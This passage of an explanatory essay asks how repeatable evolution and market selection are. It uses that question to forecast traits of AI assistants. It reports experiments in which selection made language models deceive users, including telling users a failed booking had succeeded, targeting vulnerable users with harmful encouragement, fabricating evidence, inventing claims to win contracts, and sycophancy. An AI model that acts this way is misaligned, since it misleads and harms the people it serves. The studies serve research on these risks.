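Here z₀ is the average value at the start and A, for adaptation, is the average change across all populations. H_i, for history, is the difference between the average for founder i's descendants and the overall average. C_ij, for chance, is the difference between replicates with the same founder. Chance also adds some variance to the founders' averages, which must be subtracted to estimate the variance due to history. If the three replicates from each founder have a variance of 0.03 and the averages for the twelve founders have a variance of 0.05, history accounts for 0.05 − 0.03/3 = 0.04.

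The founders initially differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants had converged on similar fitness. Selection acted directly on fitness and had largely removed the effect of history on it. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history and chance.

Later experiments found limits to this convergence. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found that fitness often converges even when genetic differences remain. The studies also suggest that convergence is less complete when populations have been apart longer or have adapted to environments that differ more. The experiments were too varied to combine in a formal meta-analysis.

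The same design would work for AI. Researchers could take a dozen base models with different training histories, train three copies of each with the same reward, and measure how often the trained models side with a mistaken user. Large differences between base models would indicate that sycophancy depends on history, while large differences between copies of the same model would indicate that it depends on chance. Researchers can restart a population of language models from identical conditions as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with a market.

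### Replicates outside the laboratory

Evolution can also repeat itself in the wild, where conditions vary more than in laboratory flasks. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, followed ten separate populations of a Californian stick insect, each for at least a decade. Some of the insects are plain green, and others have a white stripe that hides them better on plants with needle-like leaves. In all ten populations, when the share of striped insects rose one year, it tended to fall the next.

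The researchers described the pattern with a number D, the slope of the line relating each year's change to the current share. Near the equilibrium share p*, the expected change is

Δp ≈ D(p − p*).

D averaged −0.48 and ranged from −0.70 to −0.32. At that average, if the share of striped insects in a population were 10 percentage points too high, it would fall by about 5 points the following year. The likely cause is that birds learn to look for whichever form is common, which gives the rare form an advantage.

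A negative D alone would be weak evidence for this, because if a survey overestimates the share one year, the next survey will probably show a fall even if nothing has changed. But a field experiment also showed that rare forms had an advantage. The equilibrium differed between populations, and the mix of host plants explained 93% of that variation. So the environment made both the typical share and the tendency to return to it predictable, even though random disturbances kept pushing the populations away from it. Nosil and colleagues expect less repetition over longer periods, because new forms depend on which mutations happen to arise.

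HIV provides another set of natural replicates, since the virus evolves separately in each person it infects. *Parallel HIV-1 fitness landscapes shape viral dynamics in humans and macaques* (Shimagaki, Lynch and Barton, 2025) compared its evolution in two people with that of engineered viruses in 13 macaques. Seven macaques had a virus with the outer protein of the first person's founding HIV strain, and six had one with the second person's. The paper estimated the advantage of each mutation from changes in its frequency, then added these up to estimate the fitness of whole viruses.

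Fitness estimates from each person's data correlated closely with those from the corresponding macaques (0.96 and 0.95), so the selection pressures on a given founding virus were very similar in the two host species. The estimates for the two people, whose viruses had few mutations in common, agreed poorly with each other, which suggests that sharing a founding virus may have mattered a great deal.

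Shimagaki and colleagues also found that the number of macaques in which a mutation appeared was only weakly related to how much it benefited the virus. Clearly harmful mutations rarely appeared in several animals, but neutral ones often did, perhaps because some mutations arise more easily than others. A trait that appears repeatedly in viruses or AI assistants was therefore not necessarily selected for.

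### A hundred runs of the same influenza

In *Canalization of the evolutionary trajectory of the human influenza virus*, Bedford, Rambaut and Pascual (2012) simulated influenza because no one can rerun a real epidemic. Their model tracked the immune histories of 90 million hosts and a virus that could mutate to escape their immunity. After 40 simulated years, they copied the simulation's entire state and continued from it 100 times, changing only the random events.

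In the first year, all 100 virus populations made a similar jump away from existing immunity, and the northern winter epidemics were nearly the same size. After three years, little of this similarity remained. The first year was repeatable because the variants that would drive it were already circulating at low levels, while later years depended on mutations that had not yet occurred.

This agrees with the record of real forecasts, which tend to fail when new strains arrive. It also suggests a limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. Real forecasters never know every detail of the starting point, and even the simulated populations, which started out identical, stayed similar for only one to two years. That figure is specific to the model and would change with the mutation rate.

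The general direction of evolution was predictable for much longer, though not certain. Bedford and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of the full 40 years. In most of them, the virus moved away from past immunity in nearly a straight line, with antibody recognition halving about once a year. In 20, it split into long-lived branches instead, and the researchers left those runs out of their averages.

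### Eight worlds with the same songs

Customers, unlike bacteria and viruses, look at what others have chosen. The closest human counterpart to Lenski's flasks is an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On a website they built, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

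The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In one, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero and no information passed between worlds, so these eight were replicates of the same market. Downloads in the world without counts measured a song's quality, in the limited sense of its popularity when people choose independently.

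To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

u_i = (1/28) Σ |m_ij − m_ik|,

where m_ij is the share of song i in world j and the sum covers the 28 possible pairs of worlds. A song with a 2% share in four worlds and a 6% share in the other four would have an unpredictability of about 2.3 percentage points. If every world gave it the same share, the figure would be zero.

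The team ran two versions of the experiment. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to ignore. When listeners could see the counts, success was more unequal across songs than when they chose independently, and it was harder to predict which songs would become hits. The ranked list strengthened both effects.

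The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2007 that "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with 5 in 48, or about 10%, for a song picked at random. Knowing the quality therefore improved the forecast roughly fivefold, but the forecast was still wrong about half the time.

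Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the popularity ranking, so new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Most songs falsely presented as popular became more popular as a result. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking did not last for the market as a whole. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the ranking led them to music they didn't enjoy.

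The song market differs from the market for AI assistants in ways that could make outcomes for assistants more or less repeatable. Visitors could judge a song in a few minutes, while the quality of an assistant's advice may take months to become clear, which gives reputation more influence. But people use assistants repeatedly and can learn from bad experiences. Companies can also change their products or copy a rival's, whereas the songs did not change during the experiment.

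### The dispute over lock-in

In the song experiment, other people's choices influenced visitors but did not change the songs. Some products, however, become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist Brian Arthur modelled such products in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, but all also value a technology more if many earlier buyers chose it.

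Suppose that a buyer values a favourite technology by an extra amount g, and values each earlier adopter by an amount r. Once A leads by more than k = g/r adopters, even people who would prefer B choose A, and B can never catch up. This is lock-in. If each new buyer prefers A with probability p, and the market locks in when either technology leads by k, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

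When equal numbers prefer each technology, each is equally likely to win. When 60% prefer A, A wins 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10. Strong network benefits make k small, so the market locks in after a few choices and chance matters more. When network benefits are weaker, the technology that most people prefer is more likely to win.

Paul David had already offered an example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard became standard in the late nineteenth century. Typists learned the layout that offices used, which gave offices more reason to buy it. David argued that this kept out a better keyboard, which August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited US Navy experiments showing that the gains from switching repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

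Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study was badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration found no benefit from retraining typists on his keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if the Dvorak keyboard had been so much better, typewriter makers could have profited by offering it with training.

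In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that the word "lock-in" tends to combine. History may decide between two equally good products, in which case nobody loses. It may also lead people to choose a product that no one could have known was worse at the time. The outcome is an avoidable mistake only if people could have recognised and adopted something better. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that this happens often. For example, the video recorder format VHS defeated Betamax, which had reached the market first, and they attributed this to VHS's longer recording times.

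Their criticism greatly weakens the case that QWERTY is a costly mistake. It does not show that QWERTY would win again if the nineteenth century could be rerun, because the typewriter market happened only once. Forecasters need only the more modest claim that if several AI assistants are about equally good, small early events could determine which one dominates, even if users end up no worse off. The VHS case suggests that forecasters should give more weight to an advantage buyers can easily see than to a head start.

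### Giving some competitors a head start

Field experiments can measure the effect of early success in real markets by giving it to people or products at random. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied 101,281 new comments on a news site where users vote on one another's comments. They randomly gave some comments one positive vote, gave others one negative vote and left the rest alone. A positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote in favour and raised the final score by 25% on average. Negative votes had no comparable lasting effect because later readers largely corrected them.

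This asymmetry matters for products that people discover through ratings. Unearned praise may persist while unearned criticism fades, so an assistant that gets early approval could keep an undeserved advantage. However, rating a comment takes a second, and the experiment did not test products that people pay for or depend on.

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and colleagues tested four other forms of success in *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (2014). They donated money to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, gave favourable ratings to product reviews, gave awards to Wikipedia editors and added signatures to online petitions. In every case, the recipients later had more success than similar people or projects that received nothing. But larger gifts did not produce much larger effects. A first success may help mainly by separating a project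 from the many that nobody has noticed, and further advantages may then depend more on what the project offers.

### Why traits repeat more often than winners

How closely reruns match depends partly on how many ways there are to reach the same outcome. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) describes experiments with three antibiotics in which all the *E. coli* populations evolved resistance. Resistance to trimethoprim came from mutations in a single gene and its control region, which appeared in much the same order in each population. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline could arise through about a dozen genes, and the individual mutations were much less repeatable.

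In a larger example from Orgogozo, researchers grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C, about five degrees above the temperature they were used to. All of them adapted, mostly through the same two groups of genes, but with more than 1,000 different mutations. Fruit flies follow a similar pattern. The traits under selection respond very predictably, while changes in the frequencies of particular genes are much harder to predict, according to a review summarised in *Interdisciplinary approaches to predicting evolutionary biology* (Crocker, Payne and colleagues, 2023).

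In markets, which company wins is one of those details. Many companies could supply what buyers want, and buyers have little reason to care which one does, apart from reputation and lock-in.

Rare innovations are harder to forecast than common improvements, but copying makes them more predictable in a market than in a flask. If each of twelve companies independently has a 1 in 12 chance of making some discovery within a given period, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

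1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 65%.

Lenski's populations live in separate flasks, so the other eleven could not copy the one that evolved to use citrate. AI companies can copy one another, so we may be able to predict that a trait will eventually spread even when we can't predict who will discover it or when.

The maltose experiment suggests that the two main AI traits may also differ in how repeatably they evolve. Persistence directly raises an agent's score whenever the reward depends on finishing the task, so models with different histories should converge on it, as the bacteria converged in fitness. Sycophancy may be more like cell size when developers reward helpfulness or accuracy and flattery is only loosely connected with the score. Its level would then depend more on the model's earlier training and on chance. When the reward comes straight from users who enjoy agreement, selection on sycophancy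 is direct, so sycophancy should evolve as repeatably as persistence.

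## Experiments that put language models under selection

Several teams have studied selection on language models in experiments they can rerun, which isn't possible with a real market. They decide what counts as success, let some prompts or behaviours spread at the expense of others, and measure what changes. Because the researchers control the reward, they can show what it causes and in which direction, but not how strongly real markets apply the same reward, since language models or simple payment rules stand in for the buyers, voters and users.

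### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments, using simulated markets. The twenty agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each error cost 500 units, and agents could write at any length without charge. In the token market, errors carried no penalty, but each token of output cost 1 unit. Rewritten copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones.

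If an agent is right with probability a and writes T tokens, its expected income per round is

100 − 500(1 − a) in the accuracy market,
100 − T in the token market.

Agents broke even at 80% accuracy in one market and at 100 tokens in the other. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens. In either market it lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

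The experimenters did not tell the agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and the agents had no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. They could not plan for a better result, so any change had to come from the copying and rewriting of prompts. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition, including the neutral one, in which the experimenters removed and copied agents at random.

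| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The inherited material is ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to "work through each problem step by step" and to double-check calculations. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

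Token use fell in all ten runs of the token market, which gives 95% confidence that the probability of a fall under these conditions is at least 74%. No run of the token market ended with higher accuracy or token use than any run of the accuracy market. The level at which token use would settle is less certain. At 160 tokens the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so answers would probably have become even shorter if the experiment had continued.

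### Selection or a habit of rewriting?

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With ten runs, neither this rise (p = 0.12) nor the rise in token use (p = 0.13) was statistically significant. But accuracy and token use both rose, and there is a plausible cause. A language model that rewrites a prompt "with variation" may tend to add instructions, and agents with more elaborate instructions may write out more of their working.

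If this bias is real, it could account for about half of the 57-point improvement in the accuracy market. In the token market, it would have worked against selection. Accuracy there fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so the 27-point fall may understate the effect of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues found significant differences from the neutral condition for both traits in the token market and for accuracy in the accuracy market, but they could not attribute the longer answers in the accuracy market to selection.

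In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which one player gives up some of a resource and another receives twice that amount. The better-scoring half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The same selection rule therefore had different effects on different base models. But the experiment had no neutral condition, in which survival doesn't depend on score, so some of the change might have come from how each model writes new strategies.

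### How a trait changes when nobody pays for it

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where nobody paid for it. This is the correlated response that Lande and Arnold's equation describes. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and at 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection did not create the link.

Someone who knew only the payment rule could have predicted that answers would get shorter, but not that they would get worse. For that, they would also have needed to know how answer length and quality vary together, which they could have measured beforehand by trying many prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because other researchers had already established this link. For most pairs of traits in commercial models, nobody has published a comparable measurement.

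A market that also charged for errors might keep accuracy high, if errors cost enough. Compare the average agents that the two markets produced. The careful agent writes 283 more tokens than the terse one and makes 0.84 fewer errors per question. If a buyer paid 1 unit per token and also lost F units on each error, the careful agent would be the better choice when

0.84F > 283, or F > 337.

An error would have to cost the buyer more than the price of about 337 tokens. Buyers who check answers could weigh the cost of errors against the price of tokens, but buyers who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would see only the lower bill. The same reasoning may apply to whether agents persist at a task. If customers pay for every step an agent takes and rarely check whether it finished, selection could favour agents that stop early.

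In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied the general case with an abstract simulation instead of real language models. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world. Selection acted only on the scores. When score and value were uncorrelated, a quarter of the available beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they scored well but did harm. After selection, deceptive beliefs made up about 35% of those the models held, compared with none when the correlation was perfect. Selecting more aggressively made the population settle faster but hardly changed the final share. Even with a fairly good test, at a correlation of 0.8, the number of deceptive beliefs that became fixed varied by chance between runs.

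### Which founder took over

Pilgrim and colleagues also traced every final agent back to one of the twenty founders of its run. In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, a single founder's descendants made up the whole final population. This never happened in the neutral condition, although turnover was almost the same, at about two agents a round. On average, the largest lineage made up 93% of the final population in the token market, 47% in the accuracy market and 32% in the neutral condition.

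These figures show that selection in the token market was strong enough to eliminate nearly every competing line, but not whether the winner was predictable. The paper gives the size of the leading lineage in each condition but does not compare the winning founders across runs. Perhaps the founder with the shortest answers nearly always won, or a mediocre founder often won because one of its early copies received a lucky rewrite. An experimenter could find out by starting many runs from the same twenty prompts and counting how often the same founder wins.

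So far, the experiment supports only half of the contrast between repeatable traits and variable winners. The trait was repeatable, and one lineage usually won when tokens cost money, but it is unknown how much luck determined which lineage won. With twenty agents, drift could have a large effect on the outcome.

### Training on simulated approval

Selection acted on prompts in the arithmetic markets, but other experiments apply it to the model's weights by rewarding whatever an audience likes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a few months before OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

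Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something destructive, such as using drugs. In another setting, where its booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error. Filtering out training conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling.

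Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change, so a forecaster who tracked only average sycophancy would have missed the trait that training selected. The researchers did not intend their simulated ratings to represent typical users, and they acknowledge the lack of real ratings as a limitation. Their results show that training on this kind of feedback can produce these behaviours, but not how common such feedback is.

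El and Zou (2025) came closer to market conditions in *Moloch's Bargain* by making messages compete. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

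The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the version that lost the vote and trained the model to imitate the winning version, including the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments of all 20 audience members, which gave it information about why a message had won.

Majority voting can magnify a slight preference. If each of 20 people independently has a 55% chance of preferring an exaggerated pitch, and a coin toss settles ties, the exaggerated pitch wins about 67% of the time. Training on the winning pitches can therefore amplify a tendency that would be hard to notice in any one person's choices.

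### What the percentages mean

According to El and Zou's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains and the rises in harm are on different scales. The gains are in percentage points above a tie, so a 4.9% gain means the trained model won 54.9% of its contests with the untrained one. The rises in harm are relative to starting rates that were often low.

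The next table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for each behaviour. "Winners" means rejection fine-tuning and "comments" means training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners | Qwen, comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners | Llama, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
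| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The 188.6% rise is from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, which is still substantial. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

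Two of the three headline pairs of figures also combine results from different trained models. The 6.3-point sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama after text feedback, where the sales gain was 5.9 points. In the elections pair, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from the same trained model, Qwen after text feedback.

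Of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model, 18 show an increase. Both exceptions are for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales results also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because its misrepresentation rate rose by between 40% and 57% but its pitches won at most half a percentage point more often. The reported variation comes from scoring the models' messages three times, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the same models were trained again.

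The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by an average of 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment therefore more strongly supports a forecast that competition for approval favours misrepresentation and populism than a forecast that it favours every kind of harmful content.

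### Putting a price on dishonesty

The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment saw only the pitches and could not check them. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A real customer might return the case or leave a bad review, but the simulated customers could do neither.

In a newer experiment that penalized dishonesty, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models were trained to act as prosecutors in cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported how strongly it believed the defendant was guilty after each of three arguments. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check whether the prosecutor had invented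 any.

When the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved, the prosecutors became much more persuasive. Against a juror whose belief started at 10%, the smallest model's arguments moved it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Nothing in the reward discouraged dishonesty. Dishonest tactics were among those most strongly associated with success, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument.

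Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned tactic the prosecutor used, so a tactic increases the reward only if it moves the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps of training with this penalty, the models used fewer than half as many misaligned tactics as before training. They also became more persuasive, but gained much less than they did when trained without the penalty.

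This supports Boudry's expectation that developers can select against a fault they have noticed. But coercive language, such as pressing the juror to change its belief, fell more than fabrication and distortion did. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued to reward persuasion alone. Training the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence made it nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but it went on using misaligned tactics about as often.

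### How well simulated audiences stand in for people

El and Zou tested one of their results on people, who chose between pitches by the untrained Llama model and by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%). They judged which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't spend money, receive a product that might disappoint them, or decide whether to trust the seller again.

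In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users' overall preferences among the models correlated at 0.98 with those of the real participants, though this is less impressive with only four models. A simulated user's favourite matched that of the corresponding participant only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The simulated users' choices favoured sycophancy about as much as the participants' did, but were influenced far more than the participants' by a model's position on the screen.

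So simulated audiences may show which way average preferences push a model, but they predict individuals' preferences poorly. This weakness matters more for the result about targeting 2% of users than for the result about sales pitches. Kirk and colleagues also found that a model became more sycophantic when they trained it on real people's preferences, so the shift toward sycophancy is not an artefact of simulation.

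Even with better simulated users, these experiments would not show how strong commercial selection is. They use a single reward to decide which messages the model imitates, while a company also tests for safety, considers the risk of lawsuits and weighs the cost of each answer. A pitch that wins 56% of contests is worth copying, but how quickly its style spreads depends on how often sellers replace their losing pitches, which these experiments did not measure.

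### Agents that revise their own instructions

An agent can also change its behaviour by learning from its own defeats, which is closer to Lamarckian evolution than to Darwinian. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents built on six models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true skills and costs. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and the auditor, who compared their statements with the profiles. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

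Agents given no instructions about deception won between 2% and 10% of contracts before revising and between 20% and 48% afterwards. The share of conversational turns that contained a false claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six models. Even before any revision, however, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. Their experiment couldn't show this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of deceivers faced honest newcomers. It also had no condition in which agents rewrote their instructions without seeing the bidding results. Some of the increase in deception might have come from rewriting itself, as may have happened with accuracy in the neutral arithmetic condition.

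Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could also win, and those built on Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from the Gemini and Kimi agents in this group, compared with about 3.7 from agents that revised freely, although the steered agents' false claims appeared in fewer turns. It is therefore hard to credit their success to honesty. The experiment shows that an agent can learn in a single revision to win more often, while deceiving more frequently, when the client cannot check its claims.

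### Users who copy successful peers

In the last kind of experiment, users select among finished models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote strategies for three games that set individual gain against collective benefit, and the users' assistants played the games in groups of 4 or 64.

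After each round of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen peer. User i copied the model and attitude of user j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal payoffs, the chance of copying is 50%, and even the largest possible gap raises it only to 73%. A gap of 0.1 gives the better choice a growth advantage of about 0.05 per generation. That is well above 1/512, or 0.002, so by the usual rule of thumb selection should overpower drift.

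The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with selfish instructions | Most popular model | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 60% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (44%) | 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 82% | GPT-5.4 Mini (47%) | 57% |
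| Common resource | 4 | 44% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (84%) | 91% |
| Public goods | 64 | 89% | GPT-5.4 Mini (73%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 91% | GPT-5.4 Mini (87%) | 23% |
| Common resource | 64 | 81% | Claude Haiku 4.5 (47%) | 15% |

In large groups, selfish instructions spread in all three games and welfare was poor. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation did better in small groups because some of them had only cooperative assistants, and the users in those groups did well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users choose cooperation, about 6% of groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

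The incentives also change with group size. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

The most popular model depended on the game and the group size, but for a given combination, luck seems to have mattered little in some cases. In large groups playing the public goods game, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 65% of users, with a standard error of 1 percentage point over 100 runs, which implies that its share typically varied by about 10 points between runs. The standard error would have been nearly 5 points if the model had either taken over completely or vanished in each run. Someone who knew the game and the group size could therefore have forecast both the attitude and the leading model.

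Real users are less free to switch assistants than the simulated ones. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and every reason for liking an assistant other than its payoff. It also assumes that users can tell how well their peers are doing, which is easier when peers are earning money than when they are getting advice.

Which model wins also depends on which others are competing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applied selection to models playing another collective-risk game. When a single group made up the whole population, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, the selected groups reached their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In populations of more than about seven or eight agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won instead when the risk was moderate or high. The same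 models won when the researchers resampled the data or strengthened selection, but not when they weakened selection or removed one of the candidates. A forecast of the leading model can therefore fail because a competitor enters or leaves the market, even if chance plays no part.

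## Experiments on whether people prefer sycophantic assistants

Experimenters can decide what simulated users value, but a forecast about the real market depends on what people like. Many people expect competition to make assistants more sycophantic because users like agreement. Two early papers gave technical reasons to expect this. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models repeated users' opinions back to them more often than smaller ones did, and that preference training did not remove this tendency. In preference training, people choose between alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they choose. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that these choices were partly responsible for the sycophancy. Furze notes in *Synthetic Sycophants* (2024) that matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of a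 high rating.

If models keep growing and developers keep training them on people's choices, sycophancy should keep rising. Users can push the market in the same direction only if they want more agreement than today's assistants give. Most experiments have compared agreement with disagreement, so they test whether people like agreement but not whether they want more of it.

### How much more models agree than people do

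Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advice-givers. Using 3,027 requests for personal advice that a columnist or a Reddit user had already answered, they measured how often the models and the humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. When they took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

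The paper's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This figure is a gap in percentage points, though it sounds like a relative increase. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts behind it. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, or a relative increase of 123%. On the Reddit posts the gap is 51 points, and a relative increase can't be calculated because the researchers chose posts for which the human rate was zero. A summary from Stanford (2026) gives 49% as the average over these two sets.

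Most answers neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, and these rates exclude them. The next table includes them for people and six of the models.

| Adviser | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Did neither | Approval rate when the position was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
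| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 94% |

People openly disapproved in 19% of their answers, while none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7%. The models differed much more in how often they openly approved. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 approved more than three times as often as people did, while Mistral-7B approved slightly less often than people. A company could therefore cut its model's praise without making it object more often.

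### Approval compared with disapproval

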